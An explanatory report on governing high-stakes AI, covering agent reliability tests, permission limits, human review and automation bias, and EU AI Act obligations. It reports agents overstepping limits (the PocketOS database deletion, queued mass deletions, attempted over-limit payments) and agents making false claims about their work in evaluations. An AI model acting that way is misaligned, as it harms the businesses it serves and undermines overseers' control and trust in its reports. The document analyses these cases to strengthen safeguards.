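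Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, found a similar gap on 100 programming tasks selected for difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, but in all five on only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15.

Some successes recorded in agent evaluations fail closer checks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-examined the results of five agents on 108 professional tasks. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four of their conditions: regrading gave the same result, the answer came from traceable work, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and repeated runs agreed. This is a strict test, because the researchers also rejected a pass if they couldn't rerun the grader.

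Agents can also be bad at recognising when to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analytical tasks that an agent should divert instead of completing. Of 13 agents, 11 failed to handle even one of those tasks correctly in all three attempts.

### Limits that hold whatever the error rate

An owner who can't show that an agent's errors are rare enough can still limit the damage one error does. The measures below don't require an estimate of how often the agent fails, but each makes the agent less useful.

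| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Least permission: only the tools and data the task needs | A mistake in one task damaging unrelated systems | The agent gets stuck when a task needs something unexpected |
| Separate credentials: a login for each agent and environment | An agent using an employee's powers, or test work changing live data | More logins to manage, and interruptions when one expires |
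| Dry run: software lists the effects of an action before carrying it out | Actions with effects the agent did not expect | Extra time, and some tools can't rehearse an action |
| Delayed or reversible deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Storage, and slower erasure of data that should go |
| Spending cap | Losses above a set amount | Large but legitimate payments have to wait |
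| Fixed rule, which ordinary code checks before a consequential action | Any breach of a condition that the code can test | The rule also blocks unusual but legitimate cases |

The owner can often calculate in advance how much staff time a limit will require. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and 4% of them are for more than £100. A £100 limit sends 400 requests to staff, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If that is too much, the shop can use past orders to work out how much time a £150 limit would save.

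The shop needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each payment, because 2,000 wrong refunds of £99 would cost £198,000. If genuine refunds rarely exceed £5,000 a day, a daily cap of £6,000 would limit the loss from a fault that goes unnoticed for three days to £18,000. The cap would also block genuine refunds after a product recall, when thousands of customers are owed money at once.

Least permission has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including any that nobody meant it to use, like the token at PocketOS. A token that works only in the test environment can't do damage elsewhere, even if the agent finds it. Giving each agent its own credentials also lets staff cancel one agent's access without locking out everyone else, and tell from the logs which agent did what.

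Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records to a stranger. One remedy is to let the agent email only the customer whose request it is handling, but then it can't consult a supplier about a missing part.

A dry run helps only if something acts on the result. For example, a dry run of deleting a storage volume might show that it contains one live database and four backups. If the agent then decides whether to go ahead, it may repeat its original mistake. A fixed rule that blocks any deletion involving live data does not depend on the agent's judgement.

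Delays protect only against mistakes that somebody discovers in time. A 48-hour delay is ample for a database that customers use every hour, but may be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year. Delays also work for some other actions. For example, a system can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or payments until the next morning.

Fixed rules can have the same weakness as the checks on plant actions, which approved steps that were safe one at a time but harmful together. The shop's rules should therefore cover totals and sequences, such as several refunds to one bank account.

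These measures keep an agent's errors small, but it can still pay £80 to the wrong customer. The owner therefore has to measure how often such errors happen before giving the agent more authority.

### Raising autonomy on evidence

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more autonomy should be held to a higher standard of reliability. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but the same accuracy may be unacceptable if nobody does. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a restricted pilot into full use.

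*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum scores before testing begins, since an owner who sees the results first may choose minimums the agent already meets. It also keeps the scores separate, so that a high success rate can't hide a poor record of following rules.

The choice of minimum matters just as much. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, not yet validated in real deployments, that automatically gives an agent the lowest safety grade if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. This rule catches only very bad agents. An agent whose actions were unsafe 19% of the time would escape the automatic penalty, even though no shop should let it issue refunds.

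A shop could begin by letting its agent only suggest refunds, then let it pay up to £20 with a day's delay, and later up to £100. To show before each increase that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are wrong, the shop needs about 3,000 correct decisions in a row, which takes 30 days at 100 a day. Service is therefore slower for a month or more at each stage, and the shop may have to restart the count when the model is updated. Results from smaller refunds are also an imperfect guide to larger ones, which attract more fraud.

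An agent's clean record under a limit is weak evidence that the limit can safely be removed. Suppose a shop's agent may pay up to £100, and in one month it tries 40 times to pay more. The payment server refuses every time, so the shop loses nothing, but without the limit the agent would have made 40 improper payments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore includes both attempted and blocked actions among the results to report.

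### How authority grows through small changes

An agent can also gain authority that no one decided it had earned. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment agents that began by flagging anomalies for people to act on. Because the agents had been reliable, institutions then relaxed the confirmation requirements. They also raised the agents' limits for business reasons and connected them to new services. Each change was reasonable, but the result was a high-risk system under controls meant for a cautious pilot. Saxena's account draws on conversations with banks and payment networks and gives no figures, so it shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

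Small increases in an agent's limits multiply. Suppose the shop's agent starts with a limit of £20 per refund and 50 refunds a day, so it can lose at most £1,000 a day. One manager raises the refund limit to £100, another raises the daily number to 400, and a third lets the agent issue a gift card of the same value with each refund. These changes multiply the possible loss by 5, 8 and 2, so the agent can now lose £80,000 a day, although no manager approved an eightyfold increase.

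The Responsible AI Institute, where Saxena works, offers a scheme called TrustX that addresses this. It rates an agent's risk as low, medium or high based on twelve characteristics, and requires a new rating when the agent's authority, tools or access to data "materially changes". A manager can get around this requirement by arguing that each small change is not material. Comparing every proposed version with the last one that had a full review would be safer, because it would show the combined effect of small changes. The shop could also require a new review whenever the maximum daily loss doubles, whatever the cause.

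Changes by a supplier can also expand what an agent can do. If a cloud provider adds a delete function to an interface the agent already uses, the agent may be able to use that function even though its owner changed nothing.

### Standards for agents and what is binding

In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to cover interoperability, identity and security (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors, and one of its centres released a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. NIST has continued that work in blog posts, including Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

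On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and other AI systems, with ways to reduce the harm. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft defines terms for later standards and sets no limits on what an agent may do.

Much of this work concerns attackers and identity. Researchers at Princeton University, responding to NIST's questions about agent security, pointed out that agents also behave inconsistently and cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Good identity standards could also limit such accidents by making narrow credentials the default.

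Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, which is similar to the measures above.

None of these documents is binding on its own. NIST's standards and Singapore's framework are voluntary, and schemes such as TrustX bind a company only if it agrees to follow them, for example in a contract with a customer. US banking agencies have also left agents out of their guidance on model risk.

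Ordinary law still applies to the company that runs an agent. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot had only given information, and a company whose agent pays out money would probably find that argument even harder to make.

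## Human review as a safeguard

Owners of AI systems often respond to doubts about a model by saying that a person checks its output. Human review reduces harm only if the reviewer can find mistakes and stop them. A nurse who checks a triage tool's ratings needs the skill to recognise an emergency, the authority to overrule the tool, and few enough patients that she has time to examine each one properly. She also needs information that did not come from the tool, such as how the patient is breathing. A member of the public using a chatbot lacks most of these.

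Even trained staff can lack the time, information or incentive to review decisions properly. An employee who takes ten minutes to check a refund can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the shop's agent sends her 400 a day, she has 72 seconds for each. A bank clerk can't tell that an agent miscopied an income figure from a payslip if he sees only the figure, however long he looks. And if a manager questions every refusal but no approvals, reviewers will soon learn to approve.

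### The joint error calculation

A mistake gets past review only if the AI is wrong and the reviewer misses it:

harm that gets through = P(AI is wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

Suppose a triage tool is wrong about 2% of patients. A nurse who catches 90% of its mistakes lets through errors for 0.2% of patients (2% × 10%). If the tool's rating sways her so that she catches only 40%, she lets through errors for 1.2% (2% × 60%), six times as many. The lower catch rate is realistic, since clinicians in the Kenyan clinics described earlier followed a language model's harmful advice, at least in part, in 59% of cases.

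Testing the nurse without the tool would overstate the protection she gives. One reason is automation bias, which can lead people to discount even information that contradicts the AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). (The EU AI Act mentions it by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss.)

The other reason is that cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people as well. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Before seeing any advice, participants were wrong about 11% of the pairs that the AI judged correctly, but 26% of the pairs it misjudged. Their error rate over all pairs was about 12%, so using that figure to predict how many AI mistakes they would miss would have given about half the actual number.

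Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the nurse catches 90% of the tool's mistakes but wrongly changes 3% of its correct ratings, the final error rate is 0.2% + 98% × 3% ≈ 3.1%, which is higher than the tool's 2% error rate without review. That may be acceptable in triage if nearly all the new errors are needless escalations.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A real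 product should be wrong much less often, and radiologists might treat it differently.

Training people to use AI isn't enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing planted errors still did significantly worse than those who could consult suggestions without them.

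Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 lung scans and 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some radiologists still rejected half the flags while others accepted nearly all of them, so an average catch rate is a poor guide to how any one radiologist will perform.

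Improving an AI system can make its human reviewers less effective. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but its reviewers come to trust it and the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 40%. The share of all decisions that are uncaught errors then rises from 1% to 1.2%.

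Plant operators face a similar loss of attention after long periods of automation, and then too many alarms when something goes wrong. In 1994, two operators at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to HSE. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, they could not have reviewed each one. Whether milder time pressure increases automation bias is unsettled and may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment on support for operators, including AI advice, with four groups of 23 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants were mainly chemical engineering students, so the experiment can't show how years of reliable automation affect experienced operators.

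Loan officers often overrule the AI, but this doesn't always improve the decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender whose officers make the final decision after an online meeting with the applicant. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers' decisions were better than the AI's recommendations on 52% of loans, but on average they lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers did better when they used information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help. They did worse at busy times, with borrowers they knew personally, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The figures cover only approved loans, so they leave out any bad loans that the officers prevented.

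Reviewers are not a reliable check on discrimination. In an experiment with HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, EU Policy Lab (2025) found that participants were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not its designers had made it fair.

The weakest results come from people who approve an agent's actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each session included a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic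 published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but 34 participants still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. In the initial sample, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one at a time. Checking afterwards was also uncommon in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), where only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

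### When people and AI did better together

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in lending in which people and an algorithm together outperformed either alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of cases. The evaluators mostly followed the algorithm, which was already accurate, and overruled it when its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

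Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they overruled it, but made them better at choosing when to do so. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Checking whether two stated reasons contradict each other takes little effort.

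Some judges also outperform algorithmic recommendations, apparently because they have information that the algorithm lacks. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study that collected extra details from case reports, such as whether a defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. Adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the others'.

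A reviewer with no useful information beyond what the AI used can do no better than follow it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, gave 150 loan specialists applications with no such additional information. Those who saw only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They were still about 6 points less accurate than they would have been with perfect use of the score. The simpler display worked by bringing people's decisions closer to the AI's, which is the opposite of what a safeguard against the AI's mistakes needs.

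### Remedies for weak review

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer should keep the answer from swaying them, but this has a drawback if the system shows the answer only when it differs from theirs. Kokje and colleagues compared that arrangement with showing the AI's advice from the start. The AI alone misjudged 7.5% of pairs.

| Final errors, as a share of all decisions | Advice shown from the start | Own answer first, advice only on disagreement |
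|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person agreed with it | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| AI right, person wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Answering first reduced the total, though not by a statistically significant amount, and it let more of the AI's mistakes through. When the person and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted the person to check again. These shared mistakes accounted for 1.92 of the 2.82 percentage points.

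Bad advice can still mislead people who have already made their own judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-ray examinations before seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, and by 9.6 among students. Stricter ways of making people think first can work better, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective ones frustrating. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias.

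**Planted errors** measure reviewers' catch rate directly. Airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage for this purpose. A lender could put 100 applications with known AI mistakes into its officers' queue and stop them before any money moved. If the officers caught 40, their true catch rate for such mistakes would probably be between 30% and 50%. The planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the AI really makes, because officers will catch obvious ones more easily. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, but Anthropic's experiment used a planted command only to measure attention, so it doesn't show whether regular planting improves it.

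In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious errors, planted deliberately. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, where far less than half the advice is wrong. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and the light wrongly turns red for 5% of its good answers, about 70% of red lights will be false alarms, even if the light catches every mistake.

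**Review by exception** means that staff check only some cases, so they can spend more time on each. Suppose an AI makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. Staff who rush through all the cases catch 40% of the mistakes, or 80. If they review only the 1,000 cases that the AI is least sure about, they catch 90% of the mistakes in those cases. The second method catches more mistakes only if those 1,000 cases contain at least 89 of the 200. They won't if the AI is confident when it is wrong. In the agent tests described earlier, even the most accurate agent's confidence hardly distinguished its successes from its failures.

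Sending hard cases to people also assumes that people are good at them. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, human underwriters did about as well as an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex and risky ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that flagging uncertain cases can leave protected groups worse off than the model alone would, if lenders' prejudices influence which approvals they overrule.

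Selecting cases for human review by their possible consequences is safer because it doesn't depend on the AI detecting its own errors. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the automated check for his own coding but reviews by hand anything that affects other teams. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

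If two nurses each catch 40% of a tool's mistakes independently, together they catch 64%, and the share of patients with an uncaught mistake falls from 1.2% with one nurse to 0.72% with two. If both nurses see the tool's rating first, it may mislead them about the same patients, and the second review would then catch fewer mistakes.

An AI that gives a second opinion can lose its independence too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians on written cases. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. The order made no significant difference, and neither group did better than the AI alone. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and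 3% of the time when it went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the clinician's answer out of the prompt.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a second reviewer can add little. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the human testers caught six, or about 5%, well below their overall catch rate of 13.6%. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

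### Actions too fast for review

A person can't stop an action that finishes before they understand it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas someone watching the log might have seen only the result. A boiler whose pressure is rising quickly needs an automatic shutdown for the same reason.

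People can still review fast actions before they start. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge because they show what the agent is trying to do and there are fewer of them to read. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

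## How the demands differ from those on low-stakes uses

The owner of a film recommender can test a new version by releasing it. That isn't acceptable in any of the four higher-stakes uses, and what is required instead varies among them. The table gives typical good practice and the main legal duties as of December 2026, though many owners do less than it describes.

| | Film recommender | Credit decisions | Industrial control | Clinical triage | AI agents |
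|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | A trial on a small share of viewers | Predictions checked against past borrowers, and tests for discrimination | A calculated failure rate for the shutdown system, and tests of how often the controller will need it | Tests at other hospitals, silent running and ideally a randomised trial | Repeated runs of each task, and tests that the agent can't exceed its limits |
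| Who checks it | The team that built it | Independent validators at large banks, sometimes nobody at other lenders | For the shutdown system, an assessor independent of its designers | A regulator or approved assessor if it is a medical device, and the hospital | Usually only the owner |
| Control of updates | Release, then withdraw if viewers dislike it | New validation after an important change | Review of each change before anyone makes it | A new application, or a plan that the regulator approved in advance | Up to the owner, though the supplier may change the model without notice |
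| Monitoring | Viewing figures, within days | Missed payments within months, defaults after a year or more | Alarms, shutdowns and regular valve tests | Later diagnoses, including those of patients sent home | Logs, and checks that the agent left records in the right state |
| Incident reporting | None | No AI-specific duty yet | Serious accidents, under workplace safety law | Serious incidents, under medical device law | No duty specific to agents |
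| Remedy for the person harmed | Picks another film | Reasons, correction of the file and, in the EU, human review | Compensation after the injury | A complaint or negligence claim after the harm | A restored backup, or a claim against the company that runs the agent |

An industrial plant relies on a separate shutdown system for protection, so its strictest requirement, the safety integrity level (SIL), applies to that system and not to the learned controller. Triage has no equivalent safeguard. A hospital needs trials to find out whether patients do better with the tool, although regulators often accept weaker evidence.

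In lending, applicants do much of the checking, using the reasons they receive and their right to contest the decision. This helps correct individual files but does little about a cut-off that is too strict for everybody.

An agent that does whatever its owner asks has no fixed task to test in a trial, so its safety depends mainly on limiting its permissions. The owner mostly decides how narrow to make them, because the standards for agents are voluntary.

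### How the EU AI Act grades uses

The EU AI Act covers both film recommenders and credit models and grades them by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The unacceptable level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do, or because its intended use is on a list of uses in eight areas.

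The text of that list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes three of the four uses compared here:

- Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except to detect fraud.
- Point 5(d) covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", along with systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch help.
- Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

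Annex III does not mention agents, so an agent is high-risk only if it is put to a high-risk use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a set of codes for the technologies that outside assessors are competent to examine.

The entries cover less than they appear to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the credit entry excludes loans to companies, travel loans and systems that only set prices. The pricing exclusion matters because a biased interest rate can cost a borrower tens of thousands over the life of a mortgage. The infrastructure entry applies only to operators that a government has formally identified as critical, and many chemical plants fall outside the listed sectors.

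It is also unclear how the Act treats a controller like the one that saved fuel by running a boiler closer to its limit. Under the draft guidelines, a system that merely optimises performance is not a safety component, and having a separate backup counts against treating the AI as one. But under the July amendment, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is to save fuel. The final guidelines need to settle this.

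The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter on agents and chatbots. If several linked systems together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would treat them as one system. An agent that reads payslips and the credit model it feeds would then both be high-risk, whereas US bank guidance leaves out the language model. A company that advertises a high-risk use also couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding that use in its terms of service. The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

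### What high-risk systems must do, and who checks

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable training and test data, and examine them for bias
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- give users instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it
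- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system
- monitor the system after release and report serious incidents.

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these duties. For example, it doesn't specify what share of emergencies a triage tool may miss, so a provider could document everything and still test on 50 emergencies when 300 are needed to support its claim.

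The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to trained people, and a lender must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using a credit model. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's part in it, except where the AI is a safety component of infrastructure.

Conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the requirements before release. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, it currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems such as face recognition.

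| System | Who assesses conformity | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a critical power, gas or water supply | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency triage that is not a medical device | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage device that needs outside assessment under medical device law | The medical device assessor, who also checks the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
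| AI safety component in machinery, such as a camera that detects hands in a press | Whoever machinery law requires | 2 August 2028, under machinery law |
| Agent | Depends on its use | Depends on its use |
| Film recommender | Nobody | No high-risk duties |

Self-assessment is the weakest part of this scheme. A provider can hire an outsider, but for credit scoring the Act doesn't require it to.

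Firms have light duties for systems that are not high-risk. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and since August 2026 they have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in machine-readable form. For an ordinary film recommender, little applies beyond the duty to support staff understanding. A recommender on a very large online platform also comes under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that requires risk assessments and audits.

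### Reporting incidents

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Once the provider of a high-risk system establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, it must report to the authorities immediately, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. Makers of medical devices report injuries under medical device law, which has similar deadlines. Under the AI Act, they report only breaches of fundamental rights.

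Reports normally go to a national authority. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the European Parliament and Council direct its reports to the EU's AI Office instead. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure.

These reporting duties suit accidents that somebody notices, such as a burst pressure vessel. A credit model that wrongly refuses thousands of people may never produce a reportable incident, because nobody finds out that they would have repaid. The lender would have to find the problem through its own tests, such as tests for unlawful discrimination.

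Cursor probably would not have had to report the PocketOS deletion either, because maintaining car rental software is not a high-risk use. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents involving those models, but a company that only runs an agent on one has no such duty. Collections of agent accidents will therefore still depend on founders posting about them.

### The 2026 delay

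The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The July amendment postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

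The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that an official had warned of a delay a week before the deadline, saying the guidance had to provide legal certainty. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

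The main objection to the delay is that applicants and patients bear the consequences of other people's lateness. Standards make it easier to show compliance, but a provider can keep logs, test its model and report incidents without them. The argument for waiting is strongest for medical devices, because an outside assessor needs standards to assess them against. It is much weaker for incident reporting, which could have begun on time and shown where the standards needed to be strict.

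The rules for older systems lengthen the delay. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling it. A lender could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years by not redesigning it, even if changes among borrowers made a redesign necessary. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

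### Grading by sector or by authority

The Act grades a system mainly by its purpose. Rabanser and colleagues, whose agent tests appear earlier, would instead demand more reliability from agents with more autonomy. The difference shows when the same model is used to draft a case file by putting documents into a standard form, to recommend a decision to staff, and to carry out the decision itself.

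In an invented example, a model makes mistakes in 2% of 10,000 cases. When it only drafts text, staff make the decision themselves from the original documents and catch 95% of its mistakes. When it recommends a decision, staff catch 40%. When it carries out decisions itself, nobody checks them. A mistake costs £560 in lending and £30 in a shop's refunds.

| What the model does | Mistakes that get through | Loss in lending | Loss on refunds |
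|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10 | £5,600 | £300 |
| Recommends | 120 | £67,200 | £3,600 |
| Executes | 200 | £112,000 | £6,000 |

In lending, the Act's dividing line falls between the first two rows. Its exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data, and preparatory tasks, such as searching for the relevant rules. The European Commission says a system that recommends an outcome for a specific case can't count as preparatory. Under Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their finances, is always high-risk.

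Having a person approve the recommendations doesn't lower the grade, and the evidence on human review supports that choice. If a signature removed the duties, companies would hire people to sign, and reviewers who approve nearly everything would add little protection.

In the refunds column, all three jobs are outside the high-risk grade. That seems reasonable when a mistake costs £30, but the averages don't account for an agent doing something nobody asked for. The agent at PocketOS deleted a company's database while fixing a login problem, even though grading by sector puts its work in the same grade as recommending films.

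Grading by authority would catch such an agent, but customers set an agent's permissions and may change them every week, whereas a provider knows a product's purpose before selling it. Grading by authority alone would also rate a symptom chatbot as harmless because it only gives advice, even though someone who follows that advice may stay at home with a stroke.

Estimating the expected loss requires knowing both the system's sector and its authority. The sector mostly determines how severe a failure is, and the authority affects how likely a failure is to cause harm before anyone stops it. A sensible compromise would keep Annex III and add a few duties for any agent that can move large sums, delete live data or control equipment. These could include separate credentials, a delay on irreversible actions and incident reports.

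The Act already contains part of this idea. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering an agent that maintains a rental firm's database would probably require new legislation.

### Whether heavy demands protect people

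Nobody can yet measure whether the Act's high-risk duties prevent harm, because they haven't started to apply. Disappointing results elsewhere, such as those of Epic's sepsis model and the X-ray queue, support testing before release, although testing delays good tools as well as bad ones.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly people would notice a bad tool. Suppose a hospital's nurses miss 10 emergencies a year. A good triage tool would miss 6 and a bad one 20, and a year of testing would reliably tell them apart. If the tool is good, testing first costs 4 missed emergencies. If it is bad, releasing it immediately costs 10 for every year that it stays in use. With q as the probability that the tool is bad, testing first is better when

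q × 10 × (years until someone notices) > (1 − q) × 4

| How soon staff would notice a bad tool | Testing first is better if the chance of a bad tool is above |
|---|---|
| One week | 95% |
| One year | 29% |
| Five years | 7% |

This explains why light rules suit a recommender. It also suggests that regulators could sometimes accept less evidence before deployment if a hospital traces the patients it sends home. Lenders have a weaker case for the same leniency because of selective labels.

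The concern about large firms is also justified. If assurance costs €300,000, a lender with 3 million applications pays 10 cents for each, and one with 10,000 pays €30. The July amendment extends some of the relief for small firms to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They get simpler documentation, quality management scaled to their size, lower caps on fines and priority access to sandboxes, where firms test systems under a regulator's supervision.

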